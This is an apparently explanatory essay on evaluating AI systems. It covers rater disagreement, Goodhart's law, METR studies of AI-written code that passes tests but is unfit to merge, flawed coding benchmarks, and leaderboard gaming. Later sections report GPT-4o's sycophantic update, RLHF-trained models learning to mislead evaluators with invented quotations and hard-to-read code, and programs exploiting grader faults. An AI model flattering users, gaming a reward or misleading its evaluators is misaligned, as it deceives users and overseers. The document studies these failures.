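4. Anyone who publishes a score based on such labels should therefore state whose judgment it reflects.

Some of the usual evidence for stable disagreement is weaker than it looks, because carelessness would produce the same pattern. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites a finding that the rate of disagreement about an item usually stays constant however many people label it. Huang and colleagues cite research in which agreement about the quality of conversations stayed low even with 100 ratings per item. But if every rater slips on one item in ten, about a tenth of the labels will be slips whether there are five raters or a hundred.

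As with spam labels, asking the same person twice is more informative. Researchers rarely do this, and Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used roughly 100,000 repeated labels from a dataset by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The dataset contains 1.8 million online comments, each rated as toxic or not by four to ten people. On comments where 55 to 60 percent of the labels went one way, raters contradicted themselves 29 percent of the time. Two different raters would disagree on such comments nearly half the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48). If all the disagreement came from people wavering, the two rates would be equal, so a good part of it must come from stable differences between people. The gap may be somewhat overstated, because raters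 who remember their first answer look more consistent than they are.

Stable disagreements are also related to who the raters are. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) that raters with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Two later datasets record raters' backgrounds so that others can look for such patterns. DICES (2023) contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and PRISM (2024) contains the chatbot preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries. Knowing raters' backgrounds is still a poor substitute for knowing their opinions. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues note in *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) that researchers have had mixed results using demographic details to model people's ratings.

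Ratings alone can't prove that no further facts would settle a disagreement. The raters of the comment about meat might agree if they learned that its writer had been pestering a local butcher for months. There is some evidence that definitions and expertise don't end such disputes. Gordon and colleagues mention a study in which a definition of hate speech did little to improve raters' agreement, and another in which expert moderators of a single Reddit forum disagreed on 29 percent of removed posts. But when Huang and colleagues rewrote their criteria so that judges could count things, the spread between the stronger AI judges fell by 85 percent, so unclear criteria can apparently cause a lot of disagreement, at least among AI models. Counting can also change the question, though, since judges may agree on how often a chatbot gave advice and still disagree about whether that was too often.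 The second step therefore seems right about some items, but an evaluator can show this for a particular item only by supplying the missing facts and asking again.

Whether a single label is accurate depends on what it is supposed to mean. If "toxic" means that most of the newspaper's raters called the comment toxic, the label may be true, but it doesn't show whether 51 or 99 percent did. If it means that the newspaper's rules forbid the comment, a single label may be exactly right. The label is misleading when people read it as a plain fact about the comment, as they naturally do when a company says its classifier is 97 percent accurate at detecting toxicity.

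So the third step needs a qualification, but the fourth always holds. The newspaper has to name either the people whose opinions it counted or the authority whose rules it applied, but this doesn't mean that everyone's opinion deserves equal weight.

### Accuracy against individual opinions

Evaluators ordinarily test a toxicity classifier by comparing each output with the majority label. Gordon and colleagues wanted to know how many people would agree with the output, leaving aside accidental mislabels, so they compared it with each rater's "primary label", the label that person would choose most often if asked repeatedly with no memory of earlier answers.

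They begin with how often raters contradict themselves. The formula that gave the error rate of SpamOrHam's votes, 2e(1 − e), also applies to one person's repeated answers, with e as the probability that an answer departs from that person's primary label. A contradiction rate of 29.1 percent gives an e of about 0.176. Slips distort the share of "toxic" labels in the same way as they distort a spam filter's measured accuracy. If a share s of the labels for a comment are "toxic", the share of raters who really hold that view is therefore

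t = (s − e) / (1 − 2e)

If six of ten labels are "toxic", t is about 0.65. Removing the slips makes the majority somewhat larger, but 35 percent of raters still hold the opposite view. The researchers then draw new labels for each comment in its corrected proportions and score the classifier again. Where a dataset has no repeated labels, they estimate e from how well a statistical model predicts each rater's answers.

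They applied the method to a trained toxicity classifier and to ideal classifiers that always give the majority's verdict. For toxicity they used ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a toxic comment higher than a harmless one. Guessing would give an ROC AUC of 0.5.

| Task and classifier | Score against majority labels | Score against individual opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, trained classifier | 0.973 (ROC AUC) | 0.726 |
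| Toxic comments, ideal classifier | 1.0 (ROC AUC) | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles, ideal classifier | 100% (accuracy) | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages, ideal classifier | 100% (accuracy) | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs, ideal classifier | 100% (accuracy) | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence, ideal classifier | 100% (accuracy) | 99.7% |

The paper's abstract describes a correction "from .95 to .73", but those figures compare the best published classifier with the ideal one. The trained classifier's own score falls from 0.973 to 0.726.

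The ideal classifier matched only 49.4% of the "toxic" opinions, a measure called recall. The rest came from people who were in the minority on the comment they were rating. A newspaper that followed the majority would therefore leave up the comments that drew about half of its raters' objections.

The ideal classifier's accuracy is the highest that any classifier could reach, for the same reason that a shared spam filter has a ceiling. Gordon and colleagues say the same of its other results, but a classifier could exceed those. One that calls every comment toxic has perfect recall, and even the trained classifier's recall, 0.499, was slightly higher than the ideal one's. A classifier with graded scores could also exceed the ideal one's ROC AUC of 0.734, because the ideal one only answers yes or no and so can't rank a unanimous case above a close one.

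The size of the correction is uncertain too. When the researchers estimated e for the toxicity data without using the repeated labels, the ideal classifier's ROC AUC was 0.806. They also checked the method on 577 comments that some raters had labeled at least three times, which showed those raters' usual answers. The method's results were closer to the correct values than results from uncorrected labels were, but by only 27 percent for accuracy and 36 percent for ROC AUC.

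A more basic limit is that people can be consistently wrong. Someone who believes a false article about the climate will probably still believe it tomorrow, and the method counts that judgment as correct for that person. The 62.6 percent for credibility therefore mixes differences in values with ignorance, and a classifier that contradicts misinformed raters may be right. To deal with ignorance, an evaluator has to inform the raters or choose better-informed ones. The objection is weaker for toxicity, although a rater who doesn't recognize a coded slur will miss it every time.

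### One policy or many opinions

The newspaper has to either publish the comment or remove it, and its readers can fairly demand that it apply the same rule to everyone. Defenders of single labels are right that a moderation system needs one decision per comment, but the newspaper can make that decision while acknowledging that its readers disagree.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) asks dataset makers to choose between two ways of labeling. In descriptive labeling, raters report their own views, and the labels amount to a survey of opinion. In prescriptive labeling, raters apply a single view set by the guidelines, whether or not they share it. Hotmail's volunteers labeled their own mail descriptively. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends the prescriptive approach for a content moderation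 system.

The choice determines how to interpret disagreement between raters. Suppose the newspaper's guidelines allow harsh criticism of what people do but not of what they are, and two raters differ over the comment about meat. Either one of them has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the editor can correct the rater or add a sentence about diet to the guidelines. If the newspaper asked for personal opinions, the same disagreement shows that the raters' opinions differ. The worst approach is to give raters a short definition and tell them to use their own judgment, because nobody can then tell whether they disagree about what the definition means or about the comment itself.

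The newspaper may well want both kinds of label. Prescriptive labels let it measure how faithfully the system applies the rule, and a survey shows how many readers find the rule acceptable. A system could score 99 percent against the prescriptive labels while half the readers dislike what it does. In that case, improving the classifier won't help, and the editor has to decide whether to change the rule.

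### Choosing whose views count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the evaluator decide whose opinions a classifier should follow. The system needs a dataset that records who gave each label and some characteristics of the raters. Suppose the newspaper's editor asks for a jury of six vegetarians and six meat-eaters. The system draws twelve raters who fit, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this many times with newly drawn jurors and reports the median of the averages.

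The makeup of the jury can decide the outcome. Suppose vegetarians would rate the toxicity of the comment about meat at 1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, meat-eaters would rate it at 3, and the newspaper removes anything above 2. A jury with six of each would give an average of 2, so the comment would stay up. With three vegetarians and nine meat-eaters, the average would be 2.5, and the newspaper would remove it.

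An ordinary majority vote also has a jury, made up of whoever accepted the labeling job. The advantage of letting an editor pick the jury is that the editor has to write the choice down, and readers can object to it. The editor can also give extra seats to the people a comment is about, if the newspaper thinks their view should count for more.

The method depends on predicting individuals, which may be difficult. Homayounirad and colleagues worked with arguments that raters had matched to the values behind them. One argument was that a multi-party political system would bring in new ideas. One rater linked this argument to concern for all people, and another linked it to achievement and personal security. The researchers trained models on four raters and tried two ways of finding the arguments on which the raters differed. Predicting each rater's labels and comparing the predictions did worse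 than guessing, with an F1 score of at most 0.36, compared with 0.51 for guessing. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed disputes and false alarms.) A model trained to predict disagreement itself, rather than each rater's labels, reached 0.80.

So predicting that people will disagree may be easier than predicting who will take which side. The study is a good reason to compare predicted jurors with real ones before trusting the verdicts, but it doesn't show that jury learning fails, because it covered four raters, all from Western backgrounds, and a different task from toxicity. A model that can only predict which comments will be disputed is still useful, because the newspaper could send those comments to more raters or to an editor.

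Majority rule is simpler than a chosen jury, but it has costs of its own. If a fifth of the readers belong to a religious minority and the rest find jokes about that religion harmless, the minority will lose every vote on such jokes, although they are the ones the jokes are about. Majorities can also contradict themselves. Suppose the rule is to remove a comment if it insults someone and adds nothing to the debate:

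| | Insults someone? | Adds nothing? | Remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater B | Yes | No | No |
| Rater C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater has applied the rule correctly, but the majority's answers break it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) use this kind of inconsistency in *Beyond Verdicts* to argue that pooling people's moral judgments can't supply a ground truth. They add that different pooling methods give different results and that we have no basis for choosing one method over another.

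Personal standards avoid these problems for mail, where one customer can receive the shoe shop's offers without affecting anyone else. They work less well for a public conversation. If the newspaper let each reader set their own threshold for toxicity, people would reply to comments that others can't see, and someone who hid an accusation against themselves would still have to live with everyone else reading it. The newspaper would also need to learn each reader's standard, which takes many labels or a lot of guessing. For most newspapers, it seems better to have one rule for what may appear at all and let readers hide more if they wish.

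### Judging the reasoning instead of the verdict

When reasonable people disagree about the answer, an evaluator can still assess whether a system reasoned well. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' verdicts with a reference such as the votes of crowd workers, and in 27 they assessed the quality of the reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues think there is no moral ground truth except in extreme cases. They would test whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can give adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are reasonable.

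Somebody has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and people will disagree about that too, though probably less than about the verdicts inside it. It is also hard to know whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdict, and none of the 69 papers investigated this. Nearly all of them gave the model a tidy summary of a dilemma, so they didn't test whether it would notice a moral problem by itself.

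*MoReBench* (2025) is a large test of moral reasoning built along similar lines. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, one of which asks whether to force down an unappetizing meal that a friend made out of kindness. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed each set. A criterion might require the model to identify someone the decision affects or to explain how two considerations bear on each other. The experts weighted each criterion from 3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful to the answer. When two experts independently checked whether responses met the criteria, their kappa was 0.75, about twice that of the safety researchers who compared research proposals.

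The criteria should reward good reasoning whichever side it supports. To check this, the makers took 30 dilemmas with two possible choices. For each dilemma, experts in one group wrote a strong argument for a choice picked at random, and experts in a second group wrote one for the other choice. The two groups' arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if the criteria strongly favored one choice in every dilemma, each group would have argued for the favored choice about half the time and the averages would still be nearly equal. A better test would be the size of the gap between the two arguments' scores within each dilemma.

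The makers also scored the reasoning that 14 models from 2025 wrote before answering. On average, the models satisfied 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice but only 48 percent of those about integrating competing considerations. (These figures are from the paper's table. Its text gives 77.5 and 41.5 percent.) The models' overall scores had almost no correlation with their scores in mathematics, coding, general knowledge or user preference, but with so few models, a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed.

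Another 150 dilemmas test whether models can reason within a moral theory that the evaluator names. This resembles prescriptive labeling, because the theory supplies the standard and nobody has to agree that the theory is right. The models averaged about 65 percent when told to reason as utilitarians or as followers of Kant, and 57 percent as contractarians, who base morality on agreements that serve each party's interests.

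The weights in the main set still reflect the experts' values. About 83 percent of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and someone who attaches more importance to family duty than they do might give three points where they gave one. *MoReBench* replaces a dispute about the right answer with a dispute about how much each consideration matters, which was Gallie's third condition. If experts from other traditions set their own weights for the same criteria, any change in the models' ranking would show how much the choice of experts affects the results.

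## What happens when a measurable stand-in replaces judgment

Human judgment is slow and expensive to collect, so evaluators often use a stand-in measure that is easier to count, such as the tests a program passes or the thumbs-up clicks an answer gets. The measure works as long as it rises and falls with the quality people care about, but relying on it can break that correlation.

### Goodhart's law

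The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone uses them as a means of control. In the popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: the measure is inexact, so the top scorers owe part of their scores to something other than the goal. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball coach picks players by height alone and gets a tall team, but not the best one.
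- Extremal: the measure works in the ordinary range and fails outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the worst storms look milder than they are.
- Causal: someone acts on the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. A teacher who raises the marks in the register hasn't taught the pupils anything.
- Adversarial: other people pursue their own aims by exploiting the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it.

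Regressional failure is unavoidable with an inexact measure, but it is also the mildest. Suppose a test score is the sum of a program's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. The average quality of programs with a given score is then

average quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, a program that scores ten points above the mean is, on average, only five points better than the mean. An evaluator who knows this can correct for it, and the program with the higher score is still more likely to be the better one.

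The other three kinds can make a higher score worthless or even a bad sign. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal kind from AI training. If informative answers tend to be long, a system that learns to predict people's ratings may rate answers higher for being long. Selecting answers by its predictions then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

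### A bug that raised Bing's revenue

Microsoft tests changes to its search engine, Bing, by randomly dividing users between the current version and an altered one. In one experiment, a bug gave people very poor search results, yet queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, explain that people had to search again and clicked on more ads because the ads were now more relevant by comparison. Two of the executives' main goals for Bing were a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a large success in the short-term figures for queries and revenue.

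The engineers looked for a better measure by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users is not a useful measure in an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many users see each version. The number of queries per session is ambiguous, since more queries may mean that people are struggling and fewer may mean that they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user the key measure, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

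Suppose someone normally has ten sessions a month with two queries each, or 20 queries. The bug raises the number of queries per session to 2.3, for a total of 23. If the poor results later lead the person to use a rival for three of the ten sessions, Bing is left with about 16 queries. An experiment that ends before the person switches records only the increase from 20 to 23.

Sessions per user is also a stand-in, and it can mislead, since someone who gives up on a search and tries again after lunch adds a session. *Introduction and Motivation*, a later book chapter by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes Bing's criterion, which weighs revenue against several measures of user experience, including sessions per user. Using several measures makes one misleading figure less likely to decide the outcome, but someone still has to choose the weights.

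Nobody had tried to exploit the measure, and the engineers could see that the results were bad. But if a team rewarded for increasing the number of queries had made a subtler change with the same effect, they would have had figures to justify keeping it.

### Code that passes its tests

For code, the usual stand-in is a set of automated tests. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with the judgment of people who read the code. Both studies used open-source projects, where maintainers review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project.

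The first study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, used 18 tasks from two large projects that had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the original developers' tests. It passed those tests 38 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

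METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand. Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was fit to merge. The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
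| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor quality, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests indicated that the core function worked but had little relation to the other four problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing changes fit to merge, about a third of the time the original work took.

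Four changes is a very small sample. Even if half of all test-passing changes were good enough to merge, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none of the four was. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and they knew an AI had written the code.

METR's second study, in March 2026, addressed these weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from 12 Python projects. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, though they may sometimes have guessed. In the main analysis, METR counted every change that failed the tests as rejected.

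To allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34 percent becomes

34% / 68% = 50%

Test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes had passed the tests. On average, merge rates were 34.9 points below the test scores before adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of issues, while the maintainers accepted about 23 percent of their changes, or about 33 percent after adjustment.

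The adjustment assumes that the maintainers were as likely to turn down a good AI-written change as a good human one, and that they never accepted a bad one. If they sometimes accepted bad changes, the adjusted rates are too high. The 68 percent figure is also uncertain because it is based on 47 changes. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 81 percent, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. The gap is real, but its size is uncertain.

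The maintainers rejected some changes for not solving the issue, some for breaking code elsewhere in the project, and some for poor quality, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's conventions. All of these faults turned up in code that had passed the tests. The merge rate hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models.

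METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Human contributors can usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments, but each model had only one attempt, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a proposed change. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results can't show how large the gap is for current models. METR found signs that the gap was growing by about ten points a year, but the estimate fell to four points, with a standard error of twelve, when it included only models that had been the best available at their release.

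### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had released itself. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required implementation details that the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8 percent, they checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

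One issue was a request to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the issue's description. A programmer who solves the problem and gives the function a different name therefore fails the tests.

OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems are sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16 percent of the 500. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, had reported that three developers checked every problem before the benchmark's release, and had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent.

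METR had found much less of this. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. The two findings don't contradict each other, because METR hadn't chosen these changes at random, and a change that fails an unfair test may also have real faults. If strict tests rejected more good work than METR assumed, its 24-point gap is somewhat too large.

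Strict tests can favor models that saw a project's own solution during training, because those models may know the name that the tests require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible, and that leading models from three companies could reproduce some of the original fixes. High scores on such problems may reflect memory more than skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while human engineers found 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task in which the instructions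 specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

Some of the broken tasks had the opposite fault: their tests were so limited that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks. About 25 percent of all tasks therefore had faults that mostly penalize correct work, and a model that failed all of those could have scored at most 75 percent. The best score was 80.3 percent, so at least one model must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

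Thin tests are less valid because they leave out part of what people want from code, and strict tests are less valid because they add irrelevant requirements. These faults push scores in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Approval as a stand-in

When no test exists, evaluators can ask people whether they approve of the result. If the software handles one person's mail, that person's approval is the standard. But clicking "approve" records only what someone thought at that moment, and they might have thought differently a month later or if they had known more.

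On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

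Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery that could have confirmed this. OpenAI released the update anyway, began withdrawing it on April 28, and later called the release a mistake. It has since committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns, even when user trials look good.

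The trial probably measured what users liked accurately. But someone who asks whether to leave a steady job for a doubtful business may click thumbs-up when ChatGPT calls the plan brilliant, then regret the advice next year. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also pointed out that a single default personality can't suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. That is true, for the same reason that a shared spam filter can only be so accurate, but it doesn't explain the flattery, which seems to have pleased many people at once.

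Former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe considers any use of thumbs-up data risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI says thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both may be right if the ratings are better for identifying bad answers than for identifying the best ones.

### Training on approval and convincing wrong answers

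*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

The experiment used tasks with known answers, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten experienced student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could write and run their own tests.

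The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one from a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from a reward model trained on votes between chatbot answers on a public website. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they based that reward on how evaluators worked. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another, and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

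Training raised approval in all three cases but barely changed correctness. The last two columns below cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, website votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
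| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5 percent of the trained model's answers, which is worse than guessing. The question-answering models invented more convincing quotations and statistics. The programming model wrote more tangled code, which people found harder to read, so they relied on their own simple tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, it improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

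In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the question-answering part. The training program had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward models never received the passages. Under these conditions, a model can only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

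They then repeated the experiment for the website-votes reward with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or test the other question-answering reward. In programming, the original set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

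Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that real raters don't have time to check a long source either. The point about raters is reasonable, but it doesn't justify withholding the passage from the model that has to answer. The question-answering results therefore show what can happen when neither the model nor the reward has access to the facts, and they are poor evidence about ordinary training. The programming result is more credible, although nobody has repeated it with the faults corrected. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and note that training on user feedback has already caused such behavior in real products.

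### When a stand-in is good enough

Developers have good reasons to keep using stand-ins. As METR points out, tests run quickly, need no human reviewer and can be reused for every new model. Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of human evaluation for a study of a few small models. Tests also normally give the same result each time they run on the same code, whereas METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the code that their own projects had already merged.

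Unaided judgment is also unreliable at predicting which changes will help. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were designed to improve, although the teams presumably expected all of them to work. Without the measures, Microsoft might have kept many changes that did nothing or made its products worse.

A stand-in with the wrong level can still put systems in the right order, and METR does not object to using benchmarks to compare models. Its own data offer a small test of how well this works. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time:

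| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 comes first on both measures. Six of the ten pairs of models are in the same order on both, three are reversed, and one is tied on the maintainers' figures. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, so the exact positions mean little. But GPT-5's fall from second place to joint last fits its poor code quality, which the tests didn't measure.

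Rankings can also change with the choice of test. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder reports that after the firm replaced it with a different benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

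How trustworthy the top of a ranking is depends on how large the scoring errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure that equals the goal, here quality, plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. But if huge errors are common enough compared with exceptional quality, then among the highest scores, quality falls as the score rises.

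Suppose three in a thousand AI-written programs exploit a fault in the grader and get an enormous score, while the others get roughly the score they deserve. If a developer generates ten programs and keeps the top scorer, the chance that it is an exploit is 3 percent. If the developer generates a thousand programs with the same grader, the chance is 95 percent. A developer who reads the winning program before using it may notice the exploit, unless training has made faulty code harder to read, as it did in Wen and colleagues' programming task.

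## Ways of turning human judgment into scores

Evaluators who ask people instead of relying on a proxy measure end up with thousands of verdicts and need a rule for turning them into a few numbers. The easiest question for a judge is which of two outputs is better. Scoring an output from 1 to 5 is harder because judges need some idea of what a 4 is, and a strict judge's 3 may be a lenient judge's 4. Judges who differ in strictness can still pick the better of two outputs.

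### One number per system

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described a model that evaluators now widely use to turn such choices into scores. Each system has a positive number, its strength. If A's strength is a and B's is b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose judges choose A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 75 percent of the time. Then a/b is 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, and b/c is 3, so a/c is 4.5. The model predicts that A will beat C in 82 percent of comparisons (4.5/5.5), even though nobody has compared the two. Chatbot leaderboards often use a scale borrowed from chess, on which A's lead over B is 400 × log₁₀(a/b) points. Here A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 191.

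The prediction assumes that a system's strength is the same whoever is judging. Suppose instead that 60 percent of voters always prefer A and 40 percent always prefer B. A wins 60 percent of the votes and leads by 70 points, which looks like a mild general preference even though no voter has one. A company that gives everybody A will give 40 percent of its users the answer they like less every time, while letting people choose would give everybody the one they prefer. Offering a choice would gain very little if every voter instead picked A six times in ten. The evaluator can tell these cases apart by collecting several votes from each person.

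Adding a third system can reverse the majority's preference. Suppose 60 percent of voters rank the systems A, B, C, the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and each pair gets the same number of votes:

| Comparison | Actual result | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60% | A wins 42% |
| B against C | B wins 100% | B wins 82% |
| A against C | A wins 60% | A wins 78% |

When every pair gets the same number of votes, the model ranks systems by total wins. B has the most wins because everyone prefers it to C, so it finishes 53 points ahead of A, even though most voters prefer A to B. If the evaluator removes C, A leads B by 70 points. Readers can see the problem in a table like this one, but not on a leaderboard that publishes only scores.

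### LMArena and its critics

LMArena, which researchers at Berkeley started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can ask a question and get answers from two unnamed AI models. The visitor votes for one answer, or declares a tie, and then learns which models wrote them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had graduate students judge a sample of these comparisons and check the facts. The students agreed with the visitors in 72 to 83 percent of cases and with each other in 79 to 90 percent, so the votes are fairly good evidence of what a careful reader would choose. But the scores reflect the preferences of volunteers on whatever questions they choose to ask.

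Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena favored a few large companies, which could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2 and 20.4 percent of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7 percent. When the researchers raised the share of data from the site in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. They asked LMArena to stop companies from withdrawing scores and to limit the number of private versions.

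LMArena replied that testing before release helps developers find out what people like, and that a company that submits more models isn't treating other companies unfairly. It thought the paper's simulations greatly exaggerated the benefit of picking the best of many versions, because a model keeps collecting new votes after release. It also pointed out that an AI model, not the site's visitors, grades ArenaHard.

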